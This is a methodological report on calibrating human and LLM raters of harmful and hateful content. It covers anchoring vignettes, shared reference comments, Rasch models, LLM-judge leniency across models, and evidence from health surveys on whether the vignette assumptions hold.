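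Jessee's approach answers the objection that correction must hide disagreement, but it still requires vignette equivalence and response consistency, which can conflict when choosing vignettes. A vignette with a racist joke may violate vignette equivalence if groups disagree about such jokes, while one about a noisy neighbour may violate response consistency if people apply different thresholds to neighbours and to racism. Choosing cases that everyone sees alike does not fully solve this. The countries in Jiang and colleagues' survey agreed most about the most and least severe content, and nearly all of them ranked clickbait as the least severe. A clickbait vignette would probably mean much the same to everyone, but it would reveal almost nothing about where a rater moves from 2 to 3.

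## The view that shared real comments calibrate raters better

Some researchers link raters through real texts that many of the raters grade, instead of writing vignettes. V-Dem did something similar when it asked new experts to rate five past years as well as recent ones. In a harm study, the shared texts would be comments or model answers from the same source as the other texts being rated.

With shared comments (*c*) in place of vignettes, the earlier subtraction leaves the rater's real disagreement about the target items, *b*ₜ, plus two possible errors:

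*b*ₜ + (τ꜀ − τₜ) − *b*꜀.

The case for real comments depends on the middle term, τ꜀ − τₜ. It should be close to zero because a rater has little reason to apply special thresholds to a few comments that look like all the others in the batch. This makes response consistency more plausible than it is for vignettes about an invented chatbot and an invented neighbour. However, it is less plausible that everyone sees the same harm in real comments, so the last term, *b*꜀, may not be zero. Someone writing a vignette can try to avoid contested subjects, but real hateful comments are the very material that groups may see differently.

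### A corpus built around shared comments

*The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) describes the largest example, a corpus of 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. Its 11,143 raters were United States workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

The raters answered ten questions about each comment. (Rasch papers call these questions "items", but here an item is the text being graded.) The questions cover sentiment, respect, insult, humiliation, whether the comment treats a group as inferior, dehumanisation, violence, genocide, whether it attacks or defends the group, and whether it is hate speech. The hate speech question has three possible answers and the others have five.

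In *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) picked 70 reference comments to link the raters, ten for each of seven levels from supportive speech to calls for genocide. Each person got 26 comments, including six reference comments from different levels. Four people rated each ordinary comment, while every reference comment has more than 200 annotations.

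Two people who each draw six comments from the same 70 will share about half a comment on average (6 × 6/70), so most links between raters are indirect. If Ana and Ben have rated one comment in common, and Ben and Chloe another, Ana's scale can be compared with Chloe's through Ben's. Kennedy and colleagues confirmed that such chains joined all the raters and comments into a single network. The design also ensured that nobody saw only mild comments, which could have happened to the student pairs in the Atil study.

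The team also tried to reduce differences in perception before anyone gave a rating. The survey underlined known slurs, and raters who hovered over one saw a note naming the group it might insult. This helps with differences in knowledge but not in values.

### The many-facet Rasch model

Kennedy and colleagues turned the answers into scores with a many-facet Rasch model. Like V-Dem's model, it places texts and raters on one continuous scale, but it works with the odds of choosing one answer over the answer just below it. Let P(*k*) be the probability that rater *r* gives answer *k* to question *j* about comment *i*. Then

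log [P(*k*) / P(*k* − 1)] = θᵢ − δⱼ − αᵣ − κₖ.

- θᵢ is the hatefulness of the comment. A more hateful comment makes the higher answer more likely.
- δⱼ is the difficulty of the question, meaning how hateful a comment must be before people tend to say yes. It was −2.62 for negative sentiment, the easiest question, and 3.11 for genocide, the hardest.
- αᵣ is the rater's leniency. A rater with a higher α needs a more hateful comment before giving the same answer.
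- κₖ is the category step, the extra hatefulness needed to move from answer *k* − 1 to answer *k*. The steps can differ from question to question.

The last term is τ in the papers. It has a different letter here because it is a step, the point at which two neighbouring answers are equally likely. A threshold, in the sense used so far, separates all the lower answers from all the higher ones.

One reference comment, which calls its targets human cockroaches, scores 1.51. The table gives the chance that two raters would say yes to three of the questions about it. Kennedy and colleagues merged the answers to these questions into two categories, so the step can be set to zero.

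| Question | Difficulty | Rater with α = 0 | Rater with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it dehumanise the group? | 0.61 | 71% | 48% |
| Does it call for violence? | 2.22 | 33% | 15% |
| Does it call for genocide? | 3.11 | 17% | 7% |

The papers call α the rater's "severity", in the sense that a severe examiner gives low marks. In this corpus a high mark means more hatefulness, so a rater with high "severity" gives low hatefulness ratings and is what this report calls lenient. A rater with a negative α flags hatefulness readily.

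Because the terms add up, the log-odds for two raters differ by the same amount on every comment, question and answer. Kennedy and colleagues value this property, called invariance, because it means a comment's score should not depend on who rated it. They also argue that agreement between raters is no longer needed as a test of quality, since a lenient rater and a strict one should give different answers. Agreement in the corpus was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha below 0.5 on every question before the team merged any answers. The model still estimated the comments' scores with a reliability of 0.94 out of 1. That figure may be somewhat too high, because one misreading of a comment can affect all ten of a person's answers about it.

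The additive form implies that all raters would rank the comments in the same order, apart from random error, so a rater with a different view of which comments are worse does not fit the model. Researchers in the Rasch tradition treat bad fit as a sign of a problem with the raters or the questions, not as a reason to make the model more flexible. In the corpus paper, Sachdeva and colleagues excluded raters whose answers were much more or much less predictable than the model implied. They also removed people who finished too quickly, people with extreme values of α and several other kinds of suspect rater, which left 8,472 of the 11,143. Many of those excluded had probably clicked at random, but a careful rater with unusual views would also fit the model poorly, and the fit statistic alone cannot distinguish the two.

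The model also handles scale use less flexibly than V-Dem's. It gives each rater one α, which moves all the steps together, so it cannot represent a rater who avoids both ends of the scale.

### Nine models on the human scale

The closest existing test of people and language models on one harm scale uses this corpus. Sachdeva and Boudol asked nine models the same ten questions about the 70 reference comments. They fixed the comments' hatefulness and the questions' difficulty at the values estimated from human ratings, then estimated only the models' α and the category steps. The table gives the results and each model's score as of May 2026 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure of capability. The third column compares the odds that the model moves up to the next more hateful answer with the odds for a rater whose α is zero.

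| Model | α | Odds of a more hateful answer | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.18 | 1.2 times | 47.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.26 | 1.3 times | 57.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −0.40 | 1.5 times | 41.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −0.43 | 1.5 times | 46.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.49 | 1.6 times | 46.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −0.54 | 1.7 times | 51.5 |
| Grok 4.1 | −0.71 | 2.0 times | 38.6 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | −0.76 | 2.1 times | 33.3 |
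| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.27 | 3.6 times | 14.5 |

All nine models flagged hatefulness more readily than the median person. In the Atil study, by contrast, the larger models marked fewer answers as harmful than the students did. The two studies differ in material, questions and human raters, so each result could be right for its own task. But a developer cannot assume that a model's leniency measured on one task will hold on another.

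More capable models were less inclined to flag comments. Across a larger set of 33 models, α and the capability index had a correlation of 0.52, so capability accounts for about a quarter of the variation in α. Models from the same company could have very different values. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that newer training methods, the spread of reasoning models or better judgement of nuance could explain the trend. A developer who replaces an old LLM judge with a more capable one might therefore see hatefulness scores fall even if the comments have not changed.

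A single α for each model also hides differences between the questions. Sachdeva and Boudol added a term for every combination of model and question, and 30 of the 90 terms differed significantly from zero. Chance alone would produce only about nine, even at a loose 10% significance level. All nine models were more likely to answer yes to the hate speech question than their overall α would predict, and they were generally less likely to do so for dehumanisation, violence and genocide.

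Two comments illustrate the pattern. One used profanity to tell an immigrant to learn the language, and 65% of people but only 22% of the models called it dehumanising. The other described violence against disabled people. About 88% of people and models alike said it called for violence, but 75% of people and 11% of the models said it called for genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol think models read the severe questions more literally than people do, but apply the hate speech label to almost any negative language near the name of a targeted group. They suspect that safety training causes this broad use of the label.

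If they are right, part of the gap arises because people and models interpret the questions differently, which neither vignettes nor shared comments are designed to correct. The size of the gap also depends on what a study asks. A study that asked only "Is this hate speech?" would find the models further from people than they are in the table, and one that asked only about genocide might find them less likely than people to answer yes.

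Developers could miss this if they checked only whether several LLM judges agreed with one another. On the hate speech question, the models had an alpha of 0.86 with one another, among their highest, which would have made the question look especially reliable. But their average agreement with the median human answer, on a similar measure, was 0.70, the lowest of the ten questions.

Sachdeva and Boudol also checked whether the models used the answer categories in order. A step is disordered when, for example, moving from "agree" to "strongly agree" takes less hatefulness than moving from "neither" to "agree". "Agree" is then never the most likely answer, however hateful the comment. The steps were in order for sentiment, respect, humiliation and attack, but the insult and status questions each had one disordered step. The steps had no consistent order for dehumanisation, violence and genocide.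 The models still agreed with one another about violence (alpha = 0.76).

Human raters also have this problem. The corpus team had already merged the five answers to the dehumanisation, violence and genocide questions into two, because people did not distinguish the original categories well. Despite the disorder, a model's average rating still rises with θ, so higher ratings still indicate more hatefulness. But the middle categories add little information, so a vignette study of such questions would gain little from a five-point scale.

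When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions, so that genocide came first and sentiment last, most models became less likely to flag comments. The change was statistically significant only for Grok, MiniMax, GPT-OSS and Llama, the four with the lowest capability scores. For GPT-OSS, the odds changed by a factor of 1.84, a rise of 0.61 in α, which would move it from −0.76 to −0.15, level with GPT-5.4 under the original order. Asking each question in a separate prompt left most models' values much the same, but MiniMax's moved from −0.40 to −1.03. For models that shift like this, α depends on the prompt as well as the model, so a correction estimated with one questionnaire may be wrong for another. Sachdeva and Boudol collected only one answer per comment from each model and prompt, so their study does not show how much α would vary if the same prompt were repeated.

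In a separate analysis, Sachdeva and Boudol built a scale from the models' ratings alone, using 5,990 comments. The comments' rankings on this scale and the human one had a correlation of 0.916. This is a high correlation, but the sampling deliberately favoured supportive comments and very hateful ones, and most attentive raters would put those in the right order. It is therefore less informative about comments near the boundary of what a platform would remove. The two scales differed more at the severe end, where the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide lay further apart on the models' scale.

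### When a comment has no single level

Like V-Dem's model, the Rasch model gives each comment one level θᵢ for all raters. This is the same kind of assumption as vignette equivalence, but it covers every comment, including those a researcher wants to measure.

Sachdeva and Boudol's own results show the assumption failing. They added a term βᵣₘ for each combination of model *r* and targeted group *m*:

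log [P(*k*) / P(*k* − 1)] = θᵢ − δⱼ − αᵣ − κₖ − βᵣₘ.

Nine models and 14 groups gave 126 such terms, of which 82 were significant. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their overall α predicted, and most did the same for comments about Jews. The models generally flagged comments about gay people less readily than predicted. For comments about Black people, the more capable models generally flagged less readily than predicted and the less capable ones more readily. Grok and Llama had the most significant effects. With this many comments, even small effects can reach significance, so some of the 82 may be small.

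A model might see more harm in an insult to Muslims than people do, which would violate equivalence, or it might apply a lower threshold to such insults, which would violate response consistency. Both would produce the same βᵣₘ, and in both cases comments about one group cannot safely calibrate ratings of comments about another. Suppose a model's α is −0.9 for comments about group A and −0.1 for comments about group B. If all the shared comments were about group A, the correction would use −0.9 for group B too, overstating by 0.8 how readily the model flags those comments. Vignettes about group A would cause the same error. The 70 reference comments cover only some of the targeted groups, so Sachdeva and Boudol used the larger set for this analysis.

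People also rate comments differently depending on whom the comments target. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, looked at 4,276 people in the corpus who had rated comments about both Black people and white people. They estimated each person's α separately for the two kinds of comment and took the difference. A person who is lenient about everything has a high α for both, so taking the difference removes general leniency.

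The odds of a more hateful answer were 1.42 times as high when the comment targeted Black people as when it targeted white people for the median Black rater, and 0.97 times as high for the median white rater. These ratios are differences of 0.35 and −0.03 on the log scale. If a comment about white people is more hateful than one about Black people, but by less than 0.35 on that scale, the median Black rater would still tend to rate the comment about Black people higher, while the median white rater usually would not. Raters who differed only in uniform leniency would not tend to rank the two comments in opposite orders.

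In this comparison, the clearest difference was between liberals and conservatives rather than between Black and white raters. Raters were more sensitive to comments about Black people if they were liberal rather than conservative, non-religious rather than Christian, women rather than men, or queer rather than straight. Income and education made no significant difference. In a wider analysis of eight racial groups, white, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern raters were significantly more likely to see hatefulness in comments about their own group. But individuals within each group varied widely, and most people's own results were not statistically significant, so a rater's race is a poor substitute for measuring that rater directly.

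The two teams, which share two members, interpret such differences in opposite ways. Kennedy and colleagues call a rater's α "survey interpretation bias" and describe the scores without it as debiased. In the identity study, Sachdeva and colleagues use "sensitivity" instead of "bias" because "bias" suggests that a correct rating exists. They also recommend guidance to bring majority-group raters closer to the sensitivity of minority raters. That may well be a good policy, but it relies on a judgement about whose view of the harm is better, which the model cannot provide.

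### Whose average is the standard

Fixing the comments' scores at the values derived from human ratings makes the average human rater the standard for the models. More than 80% of the corpus's raters were white, all were in the United States, and nearly half had some graduate education. The scores mostly reflect what these people found hateful in comments from 2019.

Suppose one rater in ten judges a certain kind of comment to be 0.4 worse than the other nine do. This moves the average by only 0.04, so a model that judged these comments exactly as the minority did would seem to exaggerate their hatefulness by 0.36.

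This affects how to read the target-group results. The models' readiness to flag comments about Muslims could mean that the models overreact, or that the human raters, few of whom were Muslim, underreacted. The more capable models' reluctance to flag comments about Black people is relative to a mostly white pool of raters. Black raters were more sensitive to such comments than white raters, so these models probably differ even more from Black raters than from the pool's average. Sachdeva and Boudol could have used the models' scale as the standard, but that would only have replaced one average with another. They say that the choice of who sets the scale is important.

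Other statistical methods also measure models against people. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, propose a framework called Bridge, which models the gap between human and LLM ratings directly. If people see a level *h* in an answer, the LLM judge sees

β*h* + γ*X*,

where β is a stretch and *X* is a list of the answer's features, such as its length. People and the judge each have their own thresholds. The γ coefficients show which features the judge values more or less than people do. In a harm study, *X* could include the targeted group or the presence of a slur, so that γ played the part of Sachdeva and Boudol's target-group terms.

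Bridge uses the probability of every rating a model judge might give, which is hard to obtain from people. It reads these probabilities directly from the model or estimates them from 50 repeated answers. It uses them to calculate where each answer lies on the judge's continuous scale, and then finds the values of β, γ and the human thresholds that best predict the human ratings.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested six LLM judges on two collections of model answers, one rated individually and one compared in pairs. When fitted to 20 to 320 human judgements, Bridge predicted human judgements better than the judges' raw output did, even without features. With features, it showed that all six judges scored longer answers lower than people did. On the paired answers, the judges also undervalued creative and engaging writing and overvalued bold text. The tests covered the quality of answers, not harm.

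Bridge is more practical than vignettes for a developer who only wants to predict what people would say, but it is less suited to finding out why a mixed panel disagrees. Its data fix the judge's scale only up to a constant, so a judge that sees every answer as slightly worse looks the same as one with lower thresholds. It assumes one human level *h* per answer, which leaves out disagreement among people. It also corrects the judge towards human ratings, which removes real disagreement along with differences in scale use, even where the judge has detected a harm that people missed. Maia Polo and colleagues accept that the reference could be something other than human ratings, but the method still needs a reference.

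### Cost, exposure and realism

Rating shared comments takes time that people could spend on new ones. In the corpus, the median rater took 49 minutes and earned $7. Six of the 26 comments each person rated were reference comments, so these took roughly 11 minutes and cost about $1.62 per person, or $18,000 for all 11,143 people. Vignettes that took equally long to rate would cost about the same, though researchers can show them to only some raters if they are willing to estimate the others' thresholds.

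The larger difference is in preparation. The corpus team reviewed thousands of comments to find the 70, and then needed enough human ratings to fix their scores. At 200 ratings each, that is 14,000 ratings before the first model can be placed on the scale. Vignettes need careful writing and piloting, but no ratings collected beforehand. Once a reference set exists, however, adding a rater takes very little work. Sachdeva and Boudol placed 33 models on the human scale by having each rate only 70 comments. This is an advantage when developers replace their models every few months.

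Using real comments also exposes raters to abuse. The design gave every rater comments from across the scale, including some of the most hateful, and Kennedy and colleagues thank their participants for work they call "emotionally taxing". A vignette can say that someone posted a call to kill members of a religious group without reproducing the post. That is easier on the reader, but it may weaken response consistency, since a person might react less strongly to a description than to the post itself. Models will rate most of this material, but some refuse part of it. In the larger set of comments, Kimi refused to rate 104 of 5,990 and Gemini 44, while the other seven models refused none. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, refused eight of the 70 reference comments.

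Shared real comments are more realistic than vignettes because they contain the slang, sarcasm and missing context that raters face in the rest of their work. This realism also makes them harder to control. Kennedy and colleagues found that some reference comments seemed to belong at a neighbouring level, and that the average scores for two pairs of levels were close together. A real comment may not show who wrote it, which can change how raters see a reclaimed slur. A vignette can state who is speaking, and researchers can change that detail while keeping everything else the same.

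Reference comments also become dated. Those in the corpus come from 2019, so they lack the insults that appeared with the Covid pandemic. Because the whole dataset is public, newer models may have seen the comments and their human ratings in training, which could bring their ratings of these comments closer to the human scale than their ratings of new ones. New vignettes avoid this problem as long as they remain unpublished.

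## Whether the two assumptions hold among people

Vignettes correct ratings properly only if all raters see the same level in each vignette (vignette equivalence) and each rater applies the same thresholds to vignettes and targets (response consistency). Most tests of these assumptions come from health surveys, in which people rate their own memory or mobility and that of invented characters. Rice (2014) called the evidence equivocal in *Anchoring vignettes and self-assessed ratings*. The assumptions have mostly failed the stricter tests, though some failures arise because people are rating themselves, which human harm raters don't do.

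### The gap between two vignettes

Early studies tested equivalence by checking whether people put the vignettes in the expected order. This is a weak test, because two people can agree on the order and still see different levels in the vignettes. Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and colleagues (2011), in *Slipping Anchor?*, proposed a stricter one. If everyone sees the same level in each of two vignettes, everyone must also see the same gap between them. If the gap varies systematically with people's age, education or wealth, people see different levels in at least one of the vignettes.

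The test uses the gap because the ratings of a single vignette can't separate a rater's thresholds from what the rater perceives. With two vignettes and one set of thresholds, a difference in thresholds cannot make one vignette seem further from the other. The model fixes the level of one reference vignette for everybody and lets the perceived level of the others depend on the raters' characteristics *X*:

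*q*ᵢ₁ = θ₁ + *u*ᵢ₁ for the reference vignette, and

*q*ᵢⱼ = θⱼ + *X*ᵢλⱼ + *u*ᵢⱼ for the others.

The thresholds can still vary with the same characteristics. Equivalence implies that every λ is zero, so the researcher tests whether letting the λs vary freely significantly improves the model's fit. This test requires only vignette ratings, so a harm study could use it too.

Failing this test is much more informative than passing it. If Ben sees every vignette as two points milder than Ana does, the gaps between vignettes are the same for both of them, so the test misses the difference. A failure could also mean that people apply different thresholds to different vignettes. The correction assumes they don't, so it would be wrong whichever of the two caused the failure.

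Bago d'Uva and colleagues applied the test to the English Longitudinal Study of Ageing. A sample of 1,782 people aged 50 or over rated the memory and concentration of three characters. Mary mislays her keys or glasses once a week, Sue often makes mistakes with new recipes, and Eve cannot concentrate for more than 15 minutes. Three mobility vignettes described characters with increasing trouble moving around, and the analysis of those ratings covered 1,280 people aged 60 or over. Counting ties as correct, 93.4% of people put the memory vignettes in the intended order, and 94.5% did so for the mobility vignettes.

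Equivalence still failed in both domains (p < 0.001 for memory and p = 0.001 for mobility). The gaps between the memory vignettes varied with age, ethnicity, wealth and education. For mobility, the clearest differences were by education. Earlier researchers would probably have found the 93% and 94% encouraging, and many harm researchers would be pleased with figures that high.

Bago d'Uva and colleagues suggest that vague wording may be the cause. Phrases such as "often makes mistakes" and "some light household work" leave nearly as much room for interpretation as the answer "mild". The researchers advise vignette writers to name specific activities and say exactly how often problems occur.

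### The World Health Organization's vignettes

*Promises and Pitfalls of Anchoring Vignettes in Health Survey Research* (Grol-Prokopczyk, Verdes-Tennant and colleagues, 2015) applied the same test to some of the world's most widely used vignettes. The data came from the World Health Organization's ageing survey in six countries and its general health survey in four more. About 12,000 people rated the vignettes in each of eight health domains. The paper also analysed five domains in a survey of 4,528 Americans.

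Only 44% to 70% of people in the ten countries, depending on the domain, put all five vignettes in the expected order, even with ties counted as correct. Among Americans, 71% to 91% did, but they had only three vignettes to order. The stricter test rejected equivalence for all eight international sets and all five American ones.

In samples this large, even trivial differences can be statistically significant, so Grol-Prokopczyk and colleagues also looked at how large the differences were. The table, calculated from their estimates for pain, gives the distance between each vignette and the worst one as seen by men under 50 who had finished only primary school. The unit is the standard deviation of the random error in people's perceptions.

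| Pain vignette | Ghana | Mexico | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest | 3.50 | 1.29 | 3.80 |
| Second | 2.38 | 0.74 | 2.40 |
| Third | 1.53 | 0.63 | 2.30 |
| Fourth | 0.74 | 0.19 | 1.78 |

The Mexican figures are all between 26% and 41% of the Ghanaian ones. Because the model sets the random error to 1 in every country, this is roughly what would happen if Mexicans saw the same levels as Ghanaians but answered with about three times as much error. Grol-Prokopczyk and colleagues suggest another explanation, that some Mexicans thought the answer "Extreme/Cannot do" meant they could not answer the question. Only 14% of Mexicans gave this answer for the worst pain vignette, compared with 49% of people elsewhere. Under either explanation, the Mexican results are weak evidence that people saw different levels of pain in the vignettes.

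The Chinese results are harder to dismiss. Chinese respondents saw almost no difference between the second and third vignettes (0.10), while Ghanaians saw a clear one (0.85). Extra random error would have shrunk all the Chinese distances from the worst vignette, but all four are at least as large as Ghana's. The third vignette describes pain from using a computer too much. Grol-Prokopczyk and colleagues think this may mean different things in countries where computer work is common and countries where it is rare. Similarly, four of the vision vignettes mention reading, and literacy varies widely among the ten countries.

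A few pairs of countries did pass, such as Ghana and South Africa for mobility and France and the Netherlands for sleep. Researchers could therefore compare some groups legitimately, but they would have to test each pair. They couldn't fix a failing set by removing the bad vignette, because the test shows that the gaps differ but doesn't identify which vignette is responsible.

In *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults*, Hirve, Gómez-Olivé and colleagues (2013) tested similar vignettes at eight sites in Africa and Asia. Equivalence did not hold between countries for either mobility or cognition. Within single sites, it held for the mobility vignettes in Ghana, Kenya, South Africa and India, but not in Tanzania, Bangladesh, Indonesia or Vietnam.

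Passing mostly tracks sample size, so these results are weak evidence that vignettes work better within a country. The three African sites that passed had 105 to 213 respondents each, while the sites that failed had 1,003 to 2,970. India, with 1,307, was the only large site that passed. A harm study with 20 or 30 raters would be even less likely to detect a failure of the assumptions, so passing would be very weak evidence that they hold.

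A test within one site also cannot detect an interpretation of the vignettes shared by everyone at that site. On average, people at the Indian site rated the most severe memory vignette as slightly milder than the second most severe (3.33 against 3.48 on a scale of 1 to 5), though the difference was not significant. The memory vignettes still passed the test at that site because it compared only men with women, older people with younger people, and people with different amounts of schooling.

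### Experts from different continents

One might expect experts to agree more than survey respondents do about what a vignette describes. *A Pilot Study using Anchoring Vignettes and the Rasch Probabilistic Model* (Vieira, 2024) examined this for V-Dem, a project whose experts rate countries on matters such as political killings. The study used 14 vignettes about the quality of political debate. For each of seven questions, one vignette described the lowest level on the question's scale and another described the highest.

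Vieira marked a rating correct if the expert chose the category the vignette's writers intended, and then used a Rasch model to estimate each expert's accuracy and each vignette's difficulty. Some vignettes showed differential item functioning by continent, meaning they were harder for experts from one continent than for equally accurate experts from another. Vieira also found signs that the answers depended on more than one underlying quality, but vignette equivalence requires a single scale.

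The study doesn't directly test equivalence, because an expert who chooses the "wrong" category may see the described country differently or may only have unusual thresholds for that question. Still, a vignette written to be as bad as the scale allows should fall in the bottom category for almost any reasonable set of thresholds. Experts' disagreement about such extreme cases therefore gives some reason to doubt V-Dem's assumption that they all see the same level. It also suggests that specialist training would not guarantee equivalence among harm raters.

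### Rating a description of oneself

If people apply different thresholds to vignettes than to themselves, their vignette ratings can hide the difference in scales that a researcher wants to remove. Voňková (2011), in *The Use of Subjective Survey Data*, imagines two countries whose people rate their own health on different scales. If people in the first country switch to the second country's scale when they rate vignettes, the vignette ratings will match and the researcher will wrongly conclude that no correction is needed.

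The most direct test of response consistency is to have people rate descriptions of themselves without knowing it. In *Anchoring Vignettes and Response Consistency* (2011), Kapteyn, Smith and colleagues asked members of an internet panel to describe and rate their health. In a later interview, the same people rated vignettes that described their own health. A person who uses the same thresholds for both should give the vignette about the same rating as they gave themselves.

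The answers were similar in several of the five domains, but only sleep clearly passed the formal tests. For mobility, concentration, breathing and affect (mood), the tests that made the fewest statistical assumptions rejected either response consistency or one of the experiment's other requirements. One of these is that the description includes everything that mattered when people rated themselves. A full statistical model suggested that the other requirements were more likely to be the problem than response consistency.

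*The validity of anchoring vignettes*, a student thesis, repeated the experiment with 48 students for sleep, drinking and mood. In all three domains, the students on average rated their own health as worse than that of a character with the same reported problems. The difference was only marginally significant, and the sample was small. Sleep showed a difference here even though it was the only domain that passed in the larger experiment.

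People know much more about their own bad nights than three survey questions can capture, so their problems may really seem worse to them than a description of them does. Similarly, a harm rater may use the same thresholds for an abusive post and a vignette describing it, but see less harm in the vignette.

Au and Lorgelly (2014), in *Anchoring vignettes for health comparisons*, interviewed people after an online survey to find out why they might be inconsistent. Some young people found it hard to imagine someone their own age having trouble walking. Others thought they had a higher threshold for minor ailments than the average person. These are reasons for judging oneself and a stranger differently, so they have little bearing on someone grading two texts by strangers.

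A vignette's format can also matter. *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes* (Hu, Lee and colleagues, 2022) compared written vignettes with pictures showing different levels of health. Response consistency appeared to hold better for the pictures, which people also rated faster, but getting different groups to interpret the vignettes the same way remained difficult in both formats.

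### Thresholds worked out from measured health

Another approach compares the thresholds people use for vignettes with those they use for themselves. Bago d'Uva and colleagues estimated the thresholds people use for themselves from tests of memory, verbal fluency, attention, numeracy and literacy. If two groups have the same test scores but one reports more trouble with memory, they attribute the difference to the groups' thresholds. For mobility, they used a timed walk and questions about specific tasks such as climbing stairs.

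They then ran two tests. The stricter one checks whether the two sets of thresholds are the same, and it rejected consistency for both memory and mobility. But it can also reject consistency because the vignettes violate equivalence or the measurements miss something about people's health. The weaker test compares only the distances between thresholds, so it is unaffected if a group sees all the vignettes as better or worse by the same amount. It rejected consistency for mobility (p = 0.026) but not for memory (p = 0.29).

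People under 65 who were not working reported more memory trouble than their test scores predicted, but they didn't apply the same standard to the vignettes. Bago d'Uva and colleagues had expected something like this, because people may feel a need to justify not having a job. The pattern did not appear for mobility. For ethnicity, thresholds from the two methods moved in opposite directions, but only about 20 of the 1,782 people in the memory sample were not white.

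Grol-Prokopczyk and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion using vision tests, timed walks and a few other measures in the six-country ageing survey. Across the full sample, thresholds estimated from vignettes and from measured health had very similar spacing for vision and mobility, though the match for vision was poor in Russia. The comparison could not show whether the two sets of thresholds were at the same level. It would not detect someone who was uniformly more forgiving towards invented people than towards themselves, nor would a similar test detect a harm rater who was uniformly more forgiving towards invented texts.

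Hirve and colleagues had measurements at three sites, and the stricter test rejected consistency at all three. The mobility analysis covered only 293 people, 40 of them in India, and it depended on walking speed and grip strength capturing every relevant difference in mobility. The weaker comparison of spacing was more favourable to consistency in India than in Ghana or South Africa.

Correction didn't improve the ratings in these surveys, though a correction based on imperfect assumptions could still do so. In the English study, correction lowered the correlation between people's rated and measured health from 0.508 to 0.459 for memory and from 0.421 to 0.401 for mobility. In the six-country survey, correction left the countries' rankings unchanged for both vision and mobility. Ghana ranked fifth for vision before and after correction but scored best on the eye test. The correction that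 brought Chinese and Slovak ratings into line with an eye chart therefore does not seem to work for all countries.

A study of drinking among Irish students had a better result, according to Bago d'Uva and colleagues. Its vignettes gave the number of drinks a character had in a night, and the correction brought students' ratings closer to an objective measure of their drinking. People understand "six drinks" the same way, even if they disagree about whether that is "excessive". A harm vignette can give the number of insults in a post, but not the amount of harm they do.

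### When the statistical model is too rigid

Even if both assumptions hold, CHOPIT can fail because it also assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics have the same thresholds. Van Soest and Voňková (2014), in *Testing the specification of parametric models by using anchoring vignettes*, checked its results against a simpler method that only ranks each person's health among the vignettes. If CHOPIT describes the data well, the rankings it implies should match the ones people gave.

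The test rejected the standard model in all six health domains. An extended version did better. It allows for differences between people that their recorded characteristics don't explain, according to Grol-Prokopczyk and colleagues. The improvement fits other evidence that people within a country or demographic group vary a good deal in how they use scales.

The simple ranking assumes equivalence and consistency, so these results provide little evidence about whether those assumptions hold. They are another reason for a harm study to estimate each rater's thresholds separately where it has enough ratings.

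### A failure on a harm scale

An invented example shows how a failure of equivalence can affect harm ratings. Three raters use the same thresholds on a scale of 1 to 5, moving up one point at harm levels 2, 4, 6 and 8. They also see the same level of harm in the target text, so a correct method should find no difference between them.

In the mild vignette, a chatbot suggests leaving a rude note for a neighbour. In the serious one, a user is angry about a new law, and a chatbot suggests protesting outside the home of the politician who wrote it. Rater B thinks politicians should expect such protests and sees less harm in this than Rater A does. Rater C sees less harm than A in both vignettes, perhaps because neither mentions anyone being hurt.

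| Rater | Harm seen (mild, serious, target) | Ratings (mild, serious, target) | Corrected level of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 7, 5 | 2, 4, 3 | 0.5 |
| B | 3, 5.5, 5 | 2, 3, 3 | 1.0 |
| C | 1, 5, 5 | 1, 3, 3 | 1.0 |

All three raters gave the target a 3, and the uncorrected ratings correctly showed no disagreement. By the two-vignette formula, the target's corrected level is (3 − 2)/(4 − 2), or 0.5, for A and (3 − 2)/(3 − 2), or 1.0, for B. The correction makes B seem to find the target as harmful as the serious vignette, while A seems to place it only halfway between the two vignettes. Ranking the target among the vignettes does not remove this false disagreement, because the target falls between them for A and ties with the serious one for B.

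The test of Bago d'Uva and colleagues could detect B's view if many raters shared it, because B sees a gap of 2.5 between the vignettes and A sees a gap of 4. It could not detect C's view, because C also sees a gap of 4, even though the correction is just as wrong for C as for B.

CHOPIT makes the same kind of error when it compares groups. Suppose one group sees every vignette as 0.4 milder than another group does, but the two groups agree about the targets and have the same thresholds. The model treats the first group's lower vignette ratings as leniency and raises that group's estimated thresholds by 0.4. Because both groups still give the targets the same ratings, the model then overestimates the harm the first group sees in the targets by 0.4.

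### Which assumption is safer for harm

Response consistency should be easier to satisfy in harm grading than in health surveys because harm raters, like experts who place political parties on a scale, do not rate themselves. They also usually know only what the researcher shows them about a target. The vignettes can have the same format as the targets, with a user's message followed by a chatbot's answer.

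Raters may still be stricter with real texts if they know that a high rating will get a post removed, or more relaxed with a case that is obviously invented. Researchers can reduce both risks by mixing unlabelled vignettes in with the targets, if the study's ethical rules allow it.

Equivalence is the more vulnerable assumption. It failed for descriptions of swollen legs and forgotten keys, which are far less contentious than most of what harm raters see. People's views of racist posts vary with their beliefs about race, and people in different countries rank kinds of harmful content in different orders. If vignettes described such content, the correction would treat these disagreements as differences in how people use the scale, which could create false disagreements about the targets. Political vignettes are especially risky when the targets are political too, because a group may see less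 harm in both, and the correction would then remove a real disagreement.

Advice on how specific vignettes should be can conflict. Bago d'Uva and colleagues recommend specific details. *Predictors of self-rated health in older adults*, a Swedish study, describes fatigue, pain and enjoyment of life without naming any disease, on the grounds that people are more likely to interpret general descriptions in the same way. For harm, the best compromise is probably to specify what someone did and what resulted, but to leave out the party, religion or ethnic group of the people involved unless the study is about those characteristics.

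### Calibration on neutral questions

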